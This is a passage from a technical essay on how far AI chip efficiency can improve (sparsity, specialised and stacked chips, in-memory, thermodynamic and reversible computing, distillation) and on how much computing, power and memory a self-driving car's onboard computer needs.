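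Complex instructions have even less room left to save energy. A GPU uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and to collect the numbers it works on. At the 45-nanometre generation, this overhead took about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single multiplication and addition. NVIDIA then added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices. Its 128 operations use 110 picojoules, so the same 30-picojoule overhead is only about a fifth of the total. In the GPUs NVIDIA ships today, the overhead is about 11% of the total, which is the most that reducing it further could save.

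Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The developer sets two of every four weights to zero and retrains the network so that the remaining weights make up for the loss. The fixed pattern matters because hardware works best on regular data, and Dally says he published numerous bad ideas for exploiting irregular zeros before this one worked. Designers could remove more weights, but at some point the network gets worse. They can also keep adding dies, although each one needs its own silicon and power. (Dally admits that counting two dies as one GPU was cheating "a little".)

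Asked whether the next decade could match the last, Dally said that "some of the easy things have been mined" but that there was room for "a bunch of doublings". In his 2024 talk, he expected about another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in optimism, but the wires on the industry's roadmap would also allow a gain of roughly that size.

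### Chips for a single job

A chip that performs only one kind of calculation can do without most of the circuitry for handling instructions, so it uses much less energy than an ordinary processor. Dally cites an ARM processor that uses 250 picojoules to carry out an instruction that adds two 16-bit integers, though the addition itself takes only 0.032 picojoules. But a modern GPU already performs matrix arithmetic with little overhead, so a specialised AI chip's advantage over it has to come from elsewhere, such as memories that fit the task exactly or a lower voltage.

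NVIDIA's researchers measured how far this can go on a test chip of 0.153 square millimetres, made on a 5-nanometre process. At 0.46 volts, its lowest voltage, the chip performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half the inputs were zeros. That is five or six times NVIDIA's rating for Rubin at the same precision. But at that voltage the chip's 1,024 multipliers run at only about 152 megahertz, which gives 0.31 TOPS. Matching Rubin's speed would take over 110,000 copies and about eleven times as much silicon as Rubin. Trading silicon for efficiency looks much better for a smaller computer. A thousand copies would cover 153 square millimetres and deliver about 310 TOPS on little more than 3 watts, before counting main memory and the links between the copies.

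Specialised chips are already on sale for both data centres and cars. Their main risk is that the software they were designed for will change. V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a new form of attention, the step in which a model relates the words of its input to one another. According to Dally, a chip with the old form wired in couldn't have adapted. In January 2026, imec called building a new chip for every kind of AI unsustainable, because chips take years to develop and models change much faster. The risk is greater for carmakers than for data centres because customers keep their cars for many years.

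In 2016, Neil Thompson asked whether specialisation could match the gains that shrinking transistors had provided. For neural networks, the answer so far is fairly clearly yes. Doubling every two years for ten years would have given a factor of 32, and NVIDIA got a factor of 400 from improvements other than the manufacturing process. There is more reason to doubt future gains, because a designer can remove overhead only once, and after that a specialised chip depends on better transistors like any other.

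Specialised chips are also too expensive for some uses, because the design cost has to be spread over the number sold. Designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, according to Dally. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, that comes to $750 million, or $75 per chip if 10 million are sold and $7,500 if 100,000 are. Products with small markets therefore have to use general-purpose processors, which have improved only slowly since the mid-2000s.

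Dally replies that good specialisation can be quite general. Almost every neural network needs matrix multiplication, so a fast circuit for it serves a very large market while the rest of the chip stays programmable. He also thinks the core of a specialised chip is the easy part, and most of the work goes into the memory system and the network around it. In the long run he would like GPUs to supply those parts ready-made, with blank areas that a compiler turns into custom circuits for each program, though he says this is a long way off. His argument holds up well for driving software built from neural networks, but not for programs whose steps have to run one after another.

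### Stacking logic and memory

Arithmetic now takes so little energy that moving the data often takes more. At the 45-nanometre generation, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took 3.7 picojoules. Reading one of those numbers took 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 50 from a large memory spread across the chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. Carrying the address and the data across the chip accounted for 45 of the 50 picojoules.

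Fetching data from memory may limit a car's computer more than a data centre's. A language model that produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time has to read all of its weights for every token. A data centre can answer many users together, so it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. A car running that kind of model has to do the full reading for a single user.

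The version on sale today puts stacks of memory chips beside the processor, on a slab of silicon called an interposer that carries signals between them. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of this high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, and can read 8 terabytes per second from it. The memory is still improving, but partly because of smaller transistors. Samsung reported speeds of up to 13 gigabits per second on each connection for HBM4, the next version. SemiAnalysis attributes part of this speed to the bottom chip of the stack, which Samsung makes on a more advanced and more expensive process than its competitors use.

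Under imec's plan, CMOS 2.0, designers would divide a processor into layers, make each on the process that suits it and bond the layers together. In imec's *The downside of a general-purpose technology platform*, Julien Ryckaert, who leads its work on logic, observes that the transistors that need to be small aren't the ones that need to be powerful. Most drive short wires to their neighbours, so they can be tiny, but a few drive long wires and need more current. If the two groups were on separate layers, only the layer of densely packed small transistors would need the newest and most expensive process. CFETs would eventually go in that layer. Cache memory could have its own layer, and the power supply could go at the back.

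According to Always Be Curious, imec's roadmap moves cache memory onto the interposer and raises its bandwidth from 0.01 terabytes per second per square millimetre at the A14 node to 2 at A2, around 2041. One square centimetre would then supply 200 terabytes per second, 25 times what a whole B200 gets from its external memory today. Capacity would rise from 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, one square centimetre would hold 3.75 gigabytes, enough for 7.5 billion 4-bit weights, so a model of that size could run without reading its weights from distant memory. But these are targets for 15 years from now, and the date of A2 has already slipped by about five years.

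So far, imec has built only the bond between layers. In 2023 it joined two wafers with copper connections 400 nanometres apart, and imec (2026) reports a spacing of 200 nanometres, which allows at least 25 million connections per square millimetre. Every die on the wafer was aligned to within 40 nanometres. The test wafers carried wiring rather than a working processor. Design software can't yet determine how to divide a chip into such layers, and the stress that heat puts on the stack is another problem, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0*.

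Heat may be the tightest limit on stacking chips. Imec simulated a GPU with four stacks of twelve memory chips on top of it and found a peak temperature of 141.7 °C. With the memory beside the GPU and the same cooling, the peak was 69.1 °C. A combination of measures, including cooling from both sides, merging the memory stacks and halving the GPU's clock speed, lowered the stacked version's peak to 70.8 °C, Silicon Semiconductor reported in *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025). Halving the clock speed made AI training 28% slower, but Imec still expects the stacked version to do more work for the space it takes up than the conventional arrangement.

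Stacking could suit both data centres and cars. A data centre would gain more from the bandwidth and can use liquid cooling. A car's computer produces much less heat, which makes a stack easier to cool, and imec names cars among the uses for CMOS 2.0. But stacking mainly saves the energy used to move data and doesn't reduce the energy a transistor needs to switch.

### Light instead of copper

Electrical signals fade as they travel along a wire, and they fade faster at higher data rates. NVIDIA packs 72 Blackwell GPUs tightly into one cabinet partly because copper cables have to stay short at 200 gigabits per second. Light in an optical fibre fades very little over such distances. The drawback is that fibre needs a device at each end to convert between electrical signals and light.

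Data centres already use optical fibre for their longer connections. The next step is to bring optical connections into the processor's package, which shortens the electrical part of the path to millimetres. Imec's roadmap has optical interfaces on the interposer from the A10 node, around 2030, and imec expects them to form the backbone of large computing systems.

Optical links help many chips work together, but they don't make the arithmetic inside each chip more efficient. They are valuable for training, which can occupy thousands of GPUs at once. A car's computer fits in one box and has few long connections to replace, so it would benefit mainly from better models trained elsewhere.

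### Computing inside the memory

A more radical way to avoid moving weights is to do the arithmetic where they are stored. In the analog version, a grid of wires has a small adjustable resistor at each crossing. The conductance of each resistor (how easily it lets current through) represents one weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows, and the current that comes out of column j is

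I_j = G_1j · V_1 + G_2j · V_2 + … + G_nj · V_n

where V_i is the voltage on row i and G_ij is the conductance at the crossing. Each resistor multiplies by Ohm's law, and the currents add up because they flow into the same wire. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns therefore performs 65,536 multiplications in one step without fetching a single weight.

Mamaluy and colleagues expect to save energy mainly by reducing the number of events, because a handful of charge movements can replace the thousands of switching events in a digital multiplication. They estimate that a cell with two transistors and a capacitor could meet their target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for today's complete systems. This baseline makes the cell look better than a comparison with Rubin would, since Rubin's 8-bit rating works out to between 100 and 130 femtojoules per operation.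 Against Rubin, the lower end of their range would be about a hundredfold improvement and the upper end hardly any. Their estimate also covers only a single device, without the rest of the chip.

Measured chips have a much smaller advantage. Katti and colleagues compare several unconventional processors with the H100, but their H100 figure includes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. The table below excludes those operations and adds Rubin.

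| Chip | How it computes | Trillion operations per joule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM HERMES, high precision | Analog, inside memory | 2.5 |
| IBM HERMES, low precision | Analog, inside memory | 9.8 |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Digital, memory close to logic | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital, memory close to logic | 6.4 |
| H100, 8-bit | Conventional GPU | 2.8 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | Conventional GPU | 7.6–9.7 |

HERMES is a research chip made on an old 14-nanometre process, so it could still improve a great deal. But even in its less precise mode, it is only about as efficient as a mass-produced GPU. Part of the problem is that the system has to convert digital numbers into voltages and the resulting currents back into numbers, which takes energy and space. The stored conductances also vary from cell to cell and drift over time. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 avoid drift because they are digital. But they imitate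 the brain's neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, and few developers know how to train such networks. SpiNNaker2 is the only one of the four unconventional entries that is commercially available.

Katti and colleagues think this technology suits robots and other small devices better than data centres. These devices need quick answers on little power and can run a model trained elsewhere on GPUs. Loihi has steered a drone the size of an insect. A car has similar needs but a much heavier workload, and its computer would have to keep its stored weights accurate for years despite changes in temperature. If engineers can stop the weights from drifting, this is one of the few technologies that could help a car more than a data centre.

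### Letting the physics compute

Ordinary digital chips spend energy on keeping up appearances. Real components are noisy and remember their past, and signals in them can flow backwards. Designers suppress all this so that each logic gate gives the same output for the same input, in step with a clock. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, propose chips that relax some of these rules and use the natural behaviour of the circuit as the calculation. (An ASIC is a chip built for a particular application.)

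Some AI methods need random samples from a complicated probability distribution. A conventional chip generates random numbers and processes them in many steps. A physics-based chip could instead let thermal noise act on a circuit designed to settle in each state with the right probability, then read off the state. A physics-based chip can also multiply two numbers with a handful of components instead of tens or hundreds of transistors.

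The gain depends on how much of the program suits the chip. If a fraction x of the running time does, then even an infinitely fast chip can speed up the whole by at most

1 / (1 − x)

which is known as Amdahl's law. With x = 0.9 the limit is a factor of 10, and with x = 0.5 it is only 2. A similar limit applies to energy. Developers could raise x by redesigning their algorithms around the hardware, as they have already done for GPUs.

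Several of the paper's contributors work at Normal Computing, a company that builds thermodynamic chips, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. The company does have a chip to test, the CN101, which the British research agency ARIA presented in March 2026 in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip*. The most likely early uses are image generation, sampling and scientific simulation, which mostly run in data centres. Using a chip that gives a slightly different answer each time would make a car's safety testing harder.

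### Logic that doesn't erase

Landauer's bound, the minimum heat of kT·ln(2) per bit, applies to erasing information. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, its inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output isn't enough to determine which. A reversible gate never gives the same output for different inputs. One such gate receives x and y and outputs x along with a second bit, which is 1 if x and y differ. Each of the four possible inputs gives a different output, so the inputs can always be recovered. Because the gate erases nothing, Landauer's argument sets no minimum for its heat.

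Some gates erase information for only some inputs. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) simulates one that outputs y along with the NAND of x and y, which is 0 only if both are 1. The outputs reveal x when y is 1 but not when y is 0, so the gate erases one bit in half of all cases and its minimum average energy use is ½ · kT·ln(2), or about 0.35 kT. The simulated versions typically needed 10 to 100 times that. They use superconducting circuits, which work only at very low temperatures, so a real machine would also need a refrigerator.

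Escaping the bound wouldn't help much by itself, because today's transistors use over 10,000 times as much energy per switch as erasing a bit requires. Most of the heat comes from the abrupt way in which chips charge their circuits. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R all at once wastes ½CV². If the supply instead raises its voltage steadily over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is only about

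(RC / t) · CV²

Charging over a time t = 10RC loses a fifth as much energy as charging abruptly, and the loss keeps falling as t grows. The circuit can then return the charge to the supply just as gradually and reuse it. This requires information about the starting voltage, so the method works best with logic that hasn't erased the bit.

Saving energy this way requires running the chip more slowly. Halving the clock speed halves the energy lost in each operation, and the chip also performs half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that twice as many chips would then give the original speed for half the power. By the same arithmetic, cutting the power to a tenth takes ten times as many chips. At 2023 prices, an H100 cost ten times as much as five years of its electricity, so the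 extra chips would cost far more than the electricity they saved.

Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. The chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip had an energy recovery factor of 1.41 in an adder, which corresponds to a similar saving of 29%, and 1.77 in a simple array of capacitors. It ran at 500 megahertz on a 22-nanometre process.

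Vaire's first chip was also the first to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same silicon. But Earley told eeNews Europe that its logic was deliberately simple, with only adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a row), and that competitive performance and area are goals for the next chip. A 30% saving is less than one ordinary chip generation can bring. Reversible logic makes most sense where electricity or cooling is scarce and silicon is cheap. A car has limited power, but its maker also has to keep the price of the computer down, so a design that needs several times as many chips is unlikely to appear in cars early.

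### Getting the same result with less computing

Better software can make existing chips faster without a new factory. NVIDIA's engineers made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on standard tests within six months of its first results, purely by tuning their code. Such gains run out once a program uses the hardware fully, but they show that a chip's rating is a poor guide to its performance when it is new.

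Changing the model can save far more. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, beat a rival called VGG with about a tenth of the operations. DeepSeek's V3 reduced the arithmetic of attention and divided the model into "experts", only a few of which are used for any given word. In 2024 Dally expected more efficient and specialised models to bring another factor of 10 to 100, compared with 10 from hardware. He gave no date for either, and the range for models is too wide to be much of a forecast.

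For cars, the most useful method is probably distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Given the words "The car is", the teacher might consider "moving", "stopping" and "turning" all plausible, each with its own probability. The student learns to match these probabilities, which contain more information than the single word that happened to come next in the training text. NVIDIA combined this with pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a trained model. Its Minitron model, with 8 billion weights, trained on 0.4 trillion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 of about the same size had used 15 trillion. Dally reports these scores:

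| Test | Llama 3 | Minitron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 65 | 69.5 |
| Summarisation | 31 | 32 |
| Reasoning | 78 | 80.4 |
| Coding | 28 | 36.2 |

The student needed about 37 times less training data and did better on every test, but the comparison leaves out the computing needed to train the teacher. Distillation therefore moves the heavy computing to a data centre rather than eliminating it. This suits a carmaker, which can train one large teacher and copy the student into every car. Distillation would help much less if data-centre chips also stopped improving and nobody could afford to train a better teacher.

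How much an algorithm saves can also depend on the size of the job, so a rate of progress measured on the largest models may not apply to small ones. Attention is a good example. In a standard language model, the work of comparing every word with every other grows with the square of the input's length S, while the rest grows in proportion to S. If d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each word), attention's comparisons make up a share of roughly

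S / (S + 6d)

of all the arithmetic. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a width of 12,288 and an input of 2,048 tokens, so the share was under 3%. An algorithm that made these comparisons free would have sped it up by about 3%. With an input of a million tokens, the share is 93% and the same algorithm makes the model almost 15 times as fast.

Newer designs such as state-space models replace the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size. This makes them fast on long inputs, but the summary can't hold everything, so they remember details less well. NVIDIA's Hymba model combines the two methods to keep some of the benefits of each. A car that has to interpret a long stream of video might gain a lot from such designs, while one that reacts to the last few images would gain little, even on the same chip.

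## How much computing does a self-driving car need?

Nobody knows the least computing that safe driving requires, so the argument's third premise, that driving needs more computing than chips will offer, is not based on a firm number. Engineers know how much computing existing systems use and how much a car can carry. Most car computers with published ratings perform between 70 and 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and draw from tens of watts to somewhat over a hundred. The newest published driving models run far too slowly on such hardware.

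### One moment of driving

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Lin, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), built a complete driving system from the best public algorithms of the time, and it would handle the next camera image like this:

1. A neural network divides the image into regions and marks the vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and traffic signs.
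2. Meanwhile, a second program picks out landmarks and matches them with a stored map to work out where the car is.
3. Another network finds each object in the new image from its place in the last one, which shows how the pedestrian is moving and helps predict where they will go.
4. The system puts the car and the moving objects into one three-dimensional picture.
5. A planner searches for the best path and sets the lane and speed.
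6. The controls turn that path into steering, acceleration and braking.

Lin and colleagues timed the first three steps on a 16-core server and on a GPU. "Slowest" means the time that only one run in 10,000 exceeds.

| Step | Server, average (ms) | Server, slowest (ms) | GPU, average (ms) | GPU, slowest (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting objects | 7,150 | 7,734 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Tracking objects | 799 | 1,334 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
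| Locating the car | 41 | 294 | 20.3 | 54.0 |

The server took 0.1 milliseconds to combine the results and 0.5 milliseconds to plan the path, so nearly all of the computing time went to detecting objects, tracking them and locating the car. Neural networks accounted for 99% of the time spent on detection and tracking. Tracking has to wait for detection, while the car locates itself in parallel, so the server could need 9.1 seconds for one image. A car at 50 km/h travels 126 metres in that time. With all three steps on GPUs, the slowest case took 54 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 75 centimetres.

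### A tenth of a second

Lin and colleagues required a self-driving car's computer to respond within 100 milliseconds and make at least ten decisions per second. They reasoned that a car should react faster than a person, and the fastest human actions take 100 to 150 milliseconds. This target is strict, because a typical driver avoiding an accident takes 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator and 1.64 seconds to begin steering. At 100 km/h, a car covers 27 metres in 0.96 seconds and 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds. A computer that took 200 milliseconds would still react faster than most drivers, so a designer short of computing power could relax the deadline somewhat.

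A self-driving car has much less slack for rare delays. At ten decisions a second, an event with a one-in-10,000 chance per decision happens about every 17 minutes. The server located the car in 41 milliseconds on average, well within the deadline, but its slowest runs took almost three times as long as the deadline allowed. A chatbot's user hardly notices an answer that arrives a quarter of a second late, but a car needs enough computing to meet its deadline even in the worst cases, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time.

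In 2018, the deadline also limited how accurately a car could detect objects. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which doubling the image resolution raised a detection network's accuracy from 80.3% to 87.4%. Some of their systems could process 1080p video in time, but none could process 1440p video in time.

### What a car can carry

Unlike a data centre, a car has to carry its own power supply and cooling, and its computer has to survive vibration and heat. Outside the passenger cabin, the air around the electronics can reach 105 °C, while a typical Intel processor of the time had to stay below 75 °C. Lin and colleagues therefore put the computer in the cabin. But a 1-kilowatt computer would warm the cabin by 10 °C in a minute without extra cooling, and the air conditioner needs 77 watts to remove each 100 watts of heat.

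Storage and cooling nearly double the power that the computing needs. The GPUs drew 162 watts per camera, or about 1.3 kilowatts for eight cameras. A map of the whole United States took up 41 terabytes, and storing it drew another 110 watts. With cooling, the total came to about 2.5 kilowatts, which cut the range of an electric Chevrolet Bolt by 12%. Chips designed for these algorithms needed only about 140 watts for computing and 440 watts in total, which cut the range by 2%. Their slowest time was 98 milliseconds, just inside the deadline, even though they were made with manufacturing processes that were already old.

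Carmakers have since done what Lin and colleagues recommended. Tesla began fitting its own driving chips in 2019, and its two-chip computer drew about 72 watts. Liquid cooling can carry heat to a radiator without the air conditioner, and a robotaxi that serves one city doesn't need a map of the country. The 2.5-kilowatt figure is therefore a poor guide to current cars, though it shows how much power general-purpose hardware would have needed.

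Backup hardware also takes up some of a car's computing capacity. Airliners typically carry three copies of critical computers so that the others can outvote a faulty one. If a car has two chips and the second only repeats the work of the first, half of the advertised capacity adds no driving ability.

The car also can't send this work to a data centre. Eight cameras recording images of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels at 30 frames per second produce about 10 gigabits of raw data every second. Compression would greatly reduce this, but the car must also react to a pedestrian when it is in a tunnel or has no signal. A network can deliver new software, maps and occasional advice, but the car has to make urgent decisions on board.

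Price may be the tightest constraint on a family car's computer. An H100 costs about $30,000, as much as many cars. The cost of even inexpensive parts adds up when a company builds millions of cars. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw* reports that more expensive memory and storage have doubled the manufacturing cost of AI4, Tesla's current car computer.

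### What a kilowatt does to the range

The effect on range depends on speed. A car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres covers 60 kilometres in an hour at 60 km/h and uses 9 kilowatt-hours, so it draws 9 kilowatts on average. At 25 km/h, a plausible average for city traffic, it draws 3.75 kilowatts if it uses the same energy per kilometre. The computer draws its power by the hour, however far the car gets:

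| Average speed | Power for driving | Added by a 1 kW computer | Loss of range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 9 kW | 11% | 10% |
| 25 km/h | 3.75 kW | 27% | 21% |

If an air conditioner has to remove the heat, the computer effectively draws 1.77 kilowatts and adds 20% or 47% to the car's power draw. Lin and colleagues' percentages are lower because they correspond to a car that draws about 16 kilowatts, which is closer to motorway driving. Robotaxis spend much of their time in slow traffic, where the loss is largest.

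The electricity is cheap. A 1-kilowatt computer running for 12 hours in a robotaxi uses 12 kilowatt-hours, which costs $1.80 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. But 12 kilowatt-hours is a fifth of a 60-kilowatt-hour battery, and the car can't carry paying passengers while it recharges. A 1-kilowatt computer is therefore a nuisance for a robotaxi business but doesn't make the business impossible. A 100-watt computer adds less than 3% to the car's energy use, even in the city.

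### A billion computers on the road

*Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2022) estimates the emissions from onboard computers if most cars drove themselves. It multiplies the number of cars by the power of each computer, the hours of driving and the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour. If a billion cars each drove an hour a day, their 0.84-kilowatt computers would use about 307 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that electricity would emit 0.14 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the same as all data centres in 2018 by the estimate the paper uses.

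The researchers didn't know what software the cars would run, so they modelled one plausible design. A shared network processes each camera's images, and a separate network then handles each task, such as finding lanes. They measured this design on a gaming GPU and scaled the result to NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for cars. In the lightest version they simulated in detail, with 8 cameras, 10 tasks and 60 images per second, the computers in a fleet of about 1.14 billion cars would emit roughly twice as much as the data centres did.

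Sudhakar and colleagues recommend keeping each computer below 1.2 kilowatts, which they say would keep emissions under the 2018 data-centre level in 90% of cases. That limit looks too lenient. At their average inputs of 0.79 hours of driving a day and 471 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the fleet would match the data centres' emissions at about 0.9 kilowatts per computer and exceed them by a third at 1.2 kilowatts.

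For their 2050 forecast, they assumed that self-driving cars reach 95% of the market, that the computing workload doubles every three years and that electricity gets cleaner by 1.5% a year. Emissions would then stay at the 2018 data-centre level only if car chips doubled in efficiency every 1.1 years. Across the ten chips they examined, efficiency doubled every 2.8 years, though with a lot of scatter around the trend.

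Doubling every 1.1 years from 2025 to 2050 would make chips about 7 million times as efficient, and even the slower trend would make them almost 500 times as efficient. The best estimate of the physical limit for conventional chips is only about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. In this scenario, the workload would therefore have to stop growing so fast, because its energy use would be too much for the climate and the battery.

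Data centres have grown a great deal since 2022, so their 2018 emissions are now a low benchmark. Some production car computers have also turned out to need far less than 0.84 kilowatts. A billion computers that each drew 72 watts, like Tesla's from 2019, would emit about 12 million tonnes a year, less than a tenth of the 2018 data-centre figure. Emissions could still reach that figure if carmakers adopt much bigger models.

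### The computers in today's cars

The table gives figures for single chips, although a car may contain two or more.

| Chip | TOPS | Memory (GB) | Watts | Node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla HW3 | 72 (8-bit) | 8 (reported) | about 36 | 14 nm |
| Tesla AI4 | 216–576 (estimate) | 16 (presumed) | not published | 7 nm class |
| Tesla AI5 (announced) | 2,000–2,500 (precision not given) | 72 | 250–800 | 3 nm at TSMC, 2 nm at Samsung |
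| NVIDIA Orin | 254 (8-bit, sparse) | up to 64 (robot version) | 15–60 (robot version) | 8 nm |
| NVIDIA Thor | 1,000 (8-bit, sparse) or 2,000 (4-bit, sparse) | up to 128 (robot version) | 40–130 (robot version) | 4 nm class |
| Waymo | not published | not published | not published | not published |

Memory and power for the NVIDIA chips vary with the carmaker's design, so the table gives figures for the closely related modules that NVIDIA sells for robots. Very little is public about Waymo's computer. This gap matters because Waymo runs one of the largest robotaxi services. Lin and colleagues' survey lists GPUs and systems on a chip (chips that combine processors with other circuits) in Waymo's 2018 test cars.

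Tesla doesn't publish AI4's speed either. The range in the table is from 凤凰网's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026) and is based on Elon Musk's remark that AI4 was three to eight times as powerful as HW3. The low end is more likely, because Musk now says AI5 has about ten times AI4's raw computing power, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026) gives AI5 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, which implies 200 to 250 for AI4. 凤凰网 estimates 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS for AI5, but that includes a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon on top of an eightfold gain in raw computing. The fivefold gain is better left out of a table of operations.

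The ratings are also hard to compare across companies. Thor's headline rating of 2,000 TOPS, 28 times HW3's 72, is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. At 8 bits and without sparsity, Thor performs about 500 TOPS, or 7 times as many as HW3. A rating also doesn't show how often the chip waits for memory. Sudhakar and colleagues used TOPS per watt only because better measurements of car hardware were expensive and hard to get.

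Memory may matter more than TOPS. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026), the latest version of Tesla's driving software already fills AI4's memory. AI5 will have more, but it goes first to Tesla's humanoid robots and training clusters, with volume production planned for April 2027. The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reports that Tesla has also dropped AI4.5, which was meant to be the next chip in its cars. Musk considers AI4 adequate for "superhuman" driving, but he has a commercial interest in that view because he is selling cars that contain it.

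AI5's efficiency is uncertain. *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reports that Musk says AI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's products at about 10% of the cost. If AI5 reached its full rating at 250 watts, it would perform 8 to 10 trillion operations per joule, about the same as Rubin at 8 bits. If it needed 800 watts to reach that rating, it would perform only about 3 trillion.

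### A driving model that explains itself

The software has changed even more than the chips. Many companies now replace the separate programs with one large network that takes in images and produces a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which means it also describes its reasoning in words before it acts. The released version has about 11 billion weights and needs 23.7 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). That is more memory than AI4 is presumed to have.

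*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee et al., 2026) traces how Alpamayo 1 makes one decision. The model receives the last four images from each of four cameras, along with the car's path over the previous 1.6 seconds. One part of the network turns the images into tokens. A language model processes them and generates a short explanation, usually 11 to 20 tokens long, for example that the car should slow down for a pedestrian. A third part starts with 64 random pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, and refines them in ten passes into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

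The published times differ enormously:

| Version | Hardware | Time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research version, no reasoning | Workstation GPU | 29 ms |
| Research version, 40 tokens of reasoning | Workstation GPU | 99 ms |
| Released version 1.5 | Workstation GPU | 717 ms |
| Released version 1.5, optimised | Workstation GPU | 151 ms |
| Released version 1 | Small desktop computer (DGX Spark) | about 4,000 ms |

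The first two results come from NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which also describes urban road tests without human intervention. NVIDIA trained versions with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and the 99 milliseconds were probably measured on a small one, because the model wrote 40 tokens in 70 milliseconds, or 1.75 milliseconds each. The GPU can read about 3 gigabytes from its memory in that time, less than the 3.5 gigabytes that 7 billion weights take up even at 4 bits. The GPU draws 300 to 600 watts, depending on its version, so real-time performance on it doesn't show that the model would run on a typical car chip.

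*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the released model's time from 717 to 151 milliseconds without new hardware. Three-quarters of the images used in each decision were also used in the previous one, so the system processes only the new ones. A small helper model drafts several words of the explanation at once for the large model to check. The system also reuses some intermediate steps when refining the path and stores most of the weights in 4 bits each. These changes barely affected accuracy.

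Car chips would take more than six years to deliver the same 4.7-fold gain at the rate of improvement Sudhakar and colleagues found. The optimised model still misses the 100-millisecond deadline, even on a GPU that few cars could carry. Jeon and colleagues point out that a slow model can still be useful if a smaller, faster one runs alongside it.

In the 99-millisecond version of these models, interpreting the images takes 3.4 milliseconds and writing the explanation takes 70. In 2018, nearly all of the computing went into perceiving the car's surroundings, and planning took half a millisecond. Much of the newest systems' demand for computing therefore comes from making the car reason in words, which designers could choose not to do. The reasoning does seem to help, since in simulations of difficult situations the car left the road in 11% of cases with it and 17% without it.

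### How much larger could the model get?

Suppose a carmaker allows 100 watts for the computer and never raises the limit. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads, so the largest model that meets the deadline has roughly

weights = (watts × operations per joule × share of peak speed × seconds) / (2 × tokens)

The H100 performs 2.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. This estimate assumes that the car's chip matches that efficiency and reaches 30% of its peak speed in practice. Four cameras at 160 tokens per image, the default in *Alpamayo-R1*, give 640 new tokens per decision. At two operations per weight for each token, a decision takes 1,280 operations per weight. With 100 watts and 0.1 seconds per decision, the chip could run a model with 100 × 2.8 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 0.1 / 1,280, or about 6.6 billion, weights.

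Chips might become ten times as efficient without a breakthrough in voltage or wiring, and the same 100 watts could then support 66 billion weights. At the estimated physical limit, 100 watts could support 1.3 trillion.

Both figures are optimistic because reading the weights from memory also uses power. At 4 bits each, 66 billion weights take up 33 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them for each token it writes. Writing 20 tokens ten times a second means reading 6.6 terabytes per second, nearly the full memory speed of a B200 data-centre GPU. At 5 picojoules per bit, this would use 264 watts, far over the power budget. Li and colleagues' helper model gets an average of 5.6 tokens accepted at a time, which would reduce the figure to about 47 watts. Even with the helper model, a model with 1.3 trillion weights would need over 900 watts for memory alone, unless memory also improved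 or the model used only a fraction of its weights for each token.

A larger model may not be much safer. In NVIDIA's tests, increasing the model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights reduced the error in the predicted path by 11%. If that trend continued, a further tenfold increase would reduce the error by about 10%. Path error is only loosely related to crashes, so the effect on safety could be larger or smaller. A carmaker might do better to use the extra efficiency for sharper cameras, a second computer or a lower price.

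### Why nobody knows the minimum

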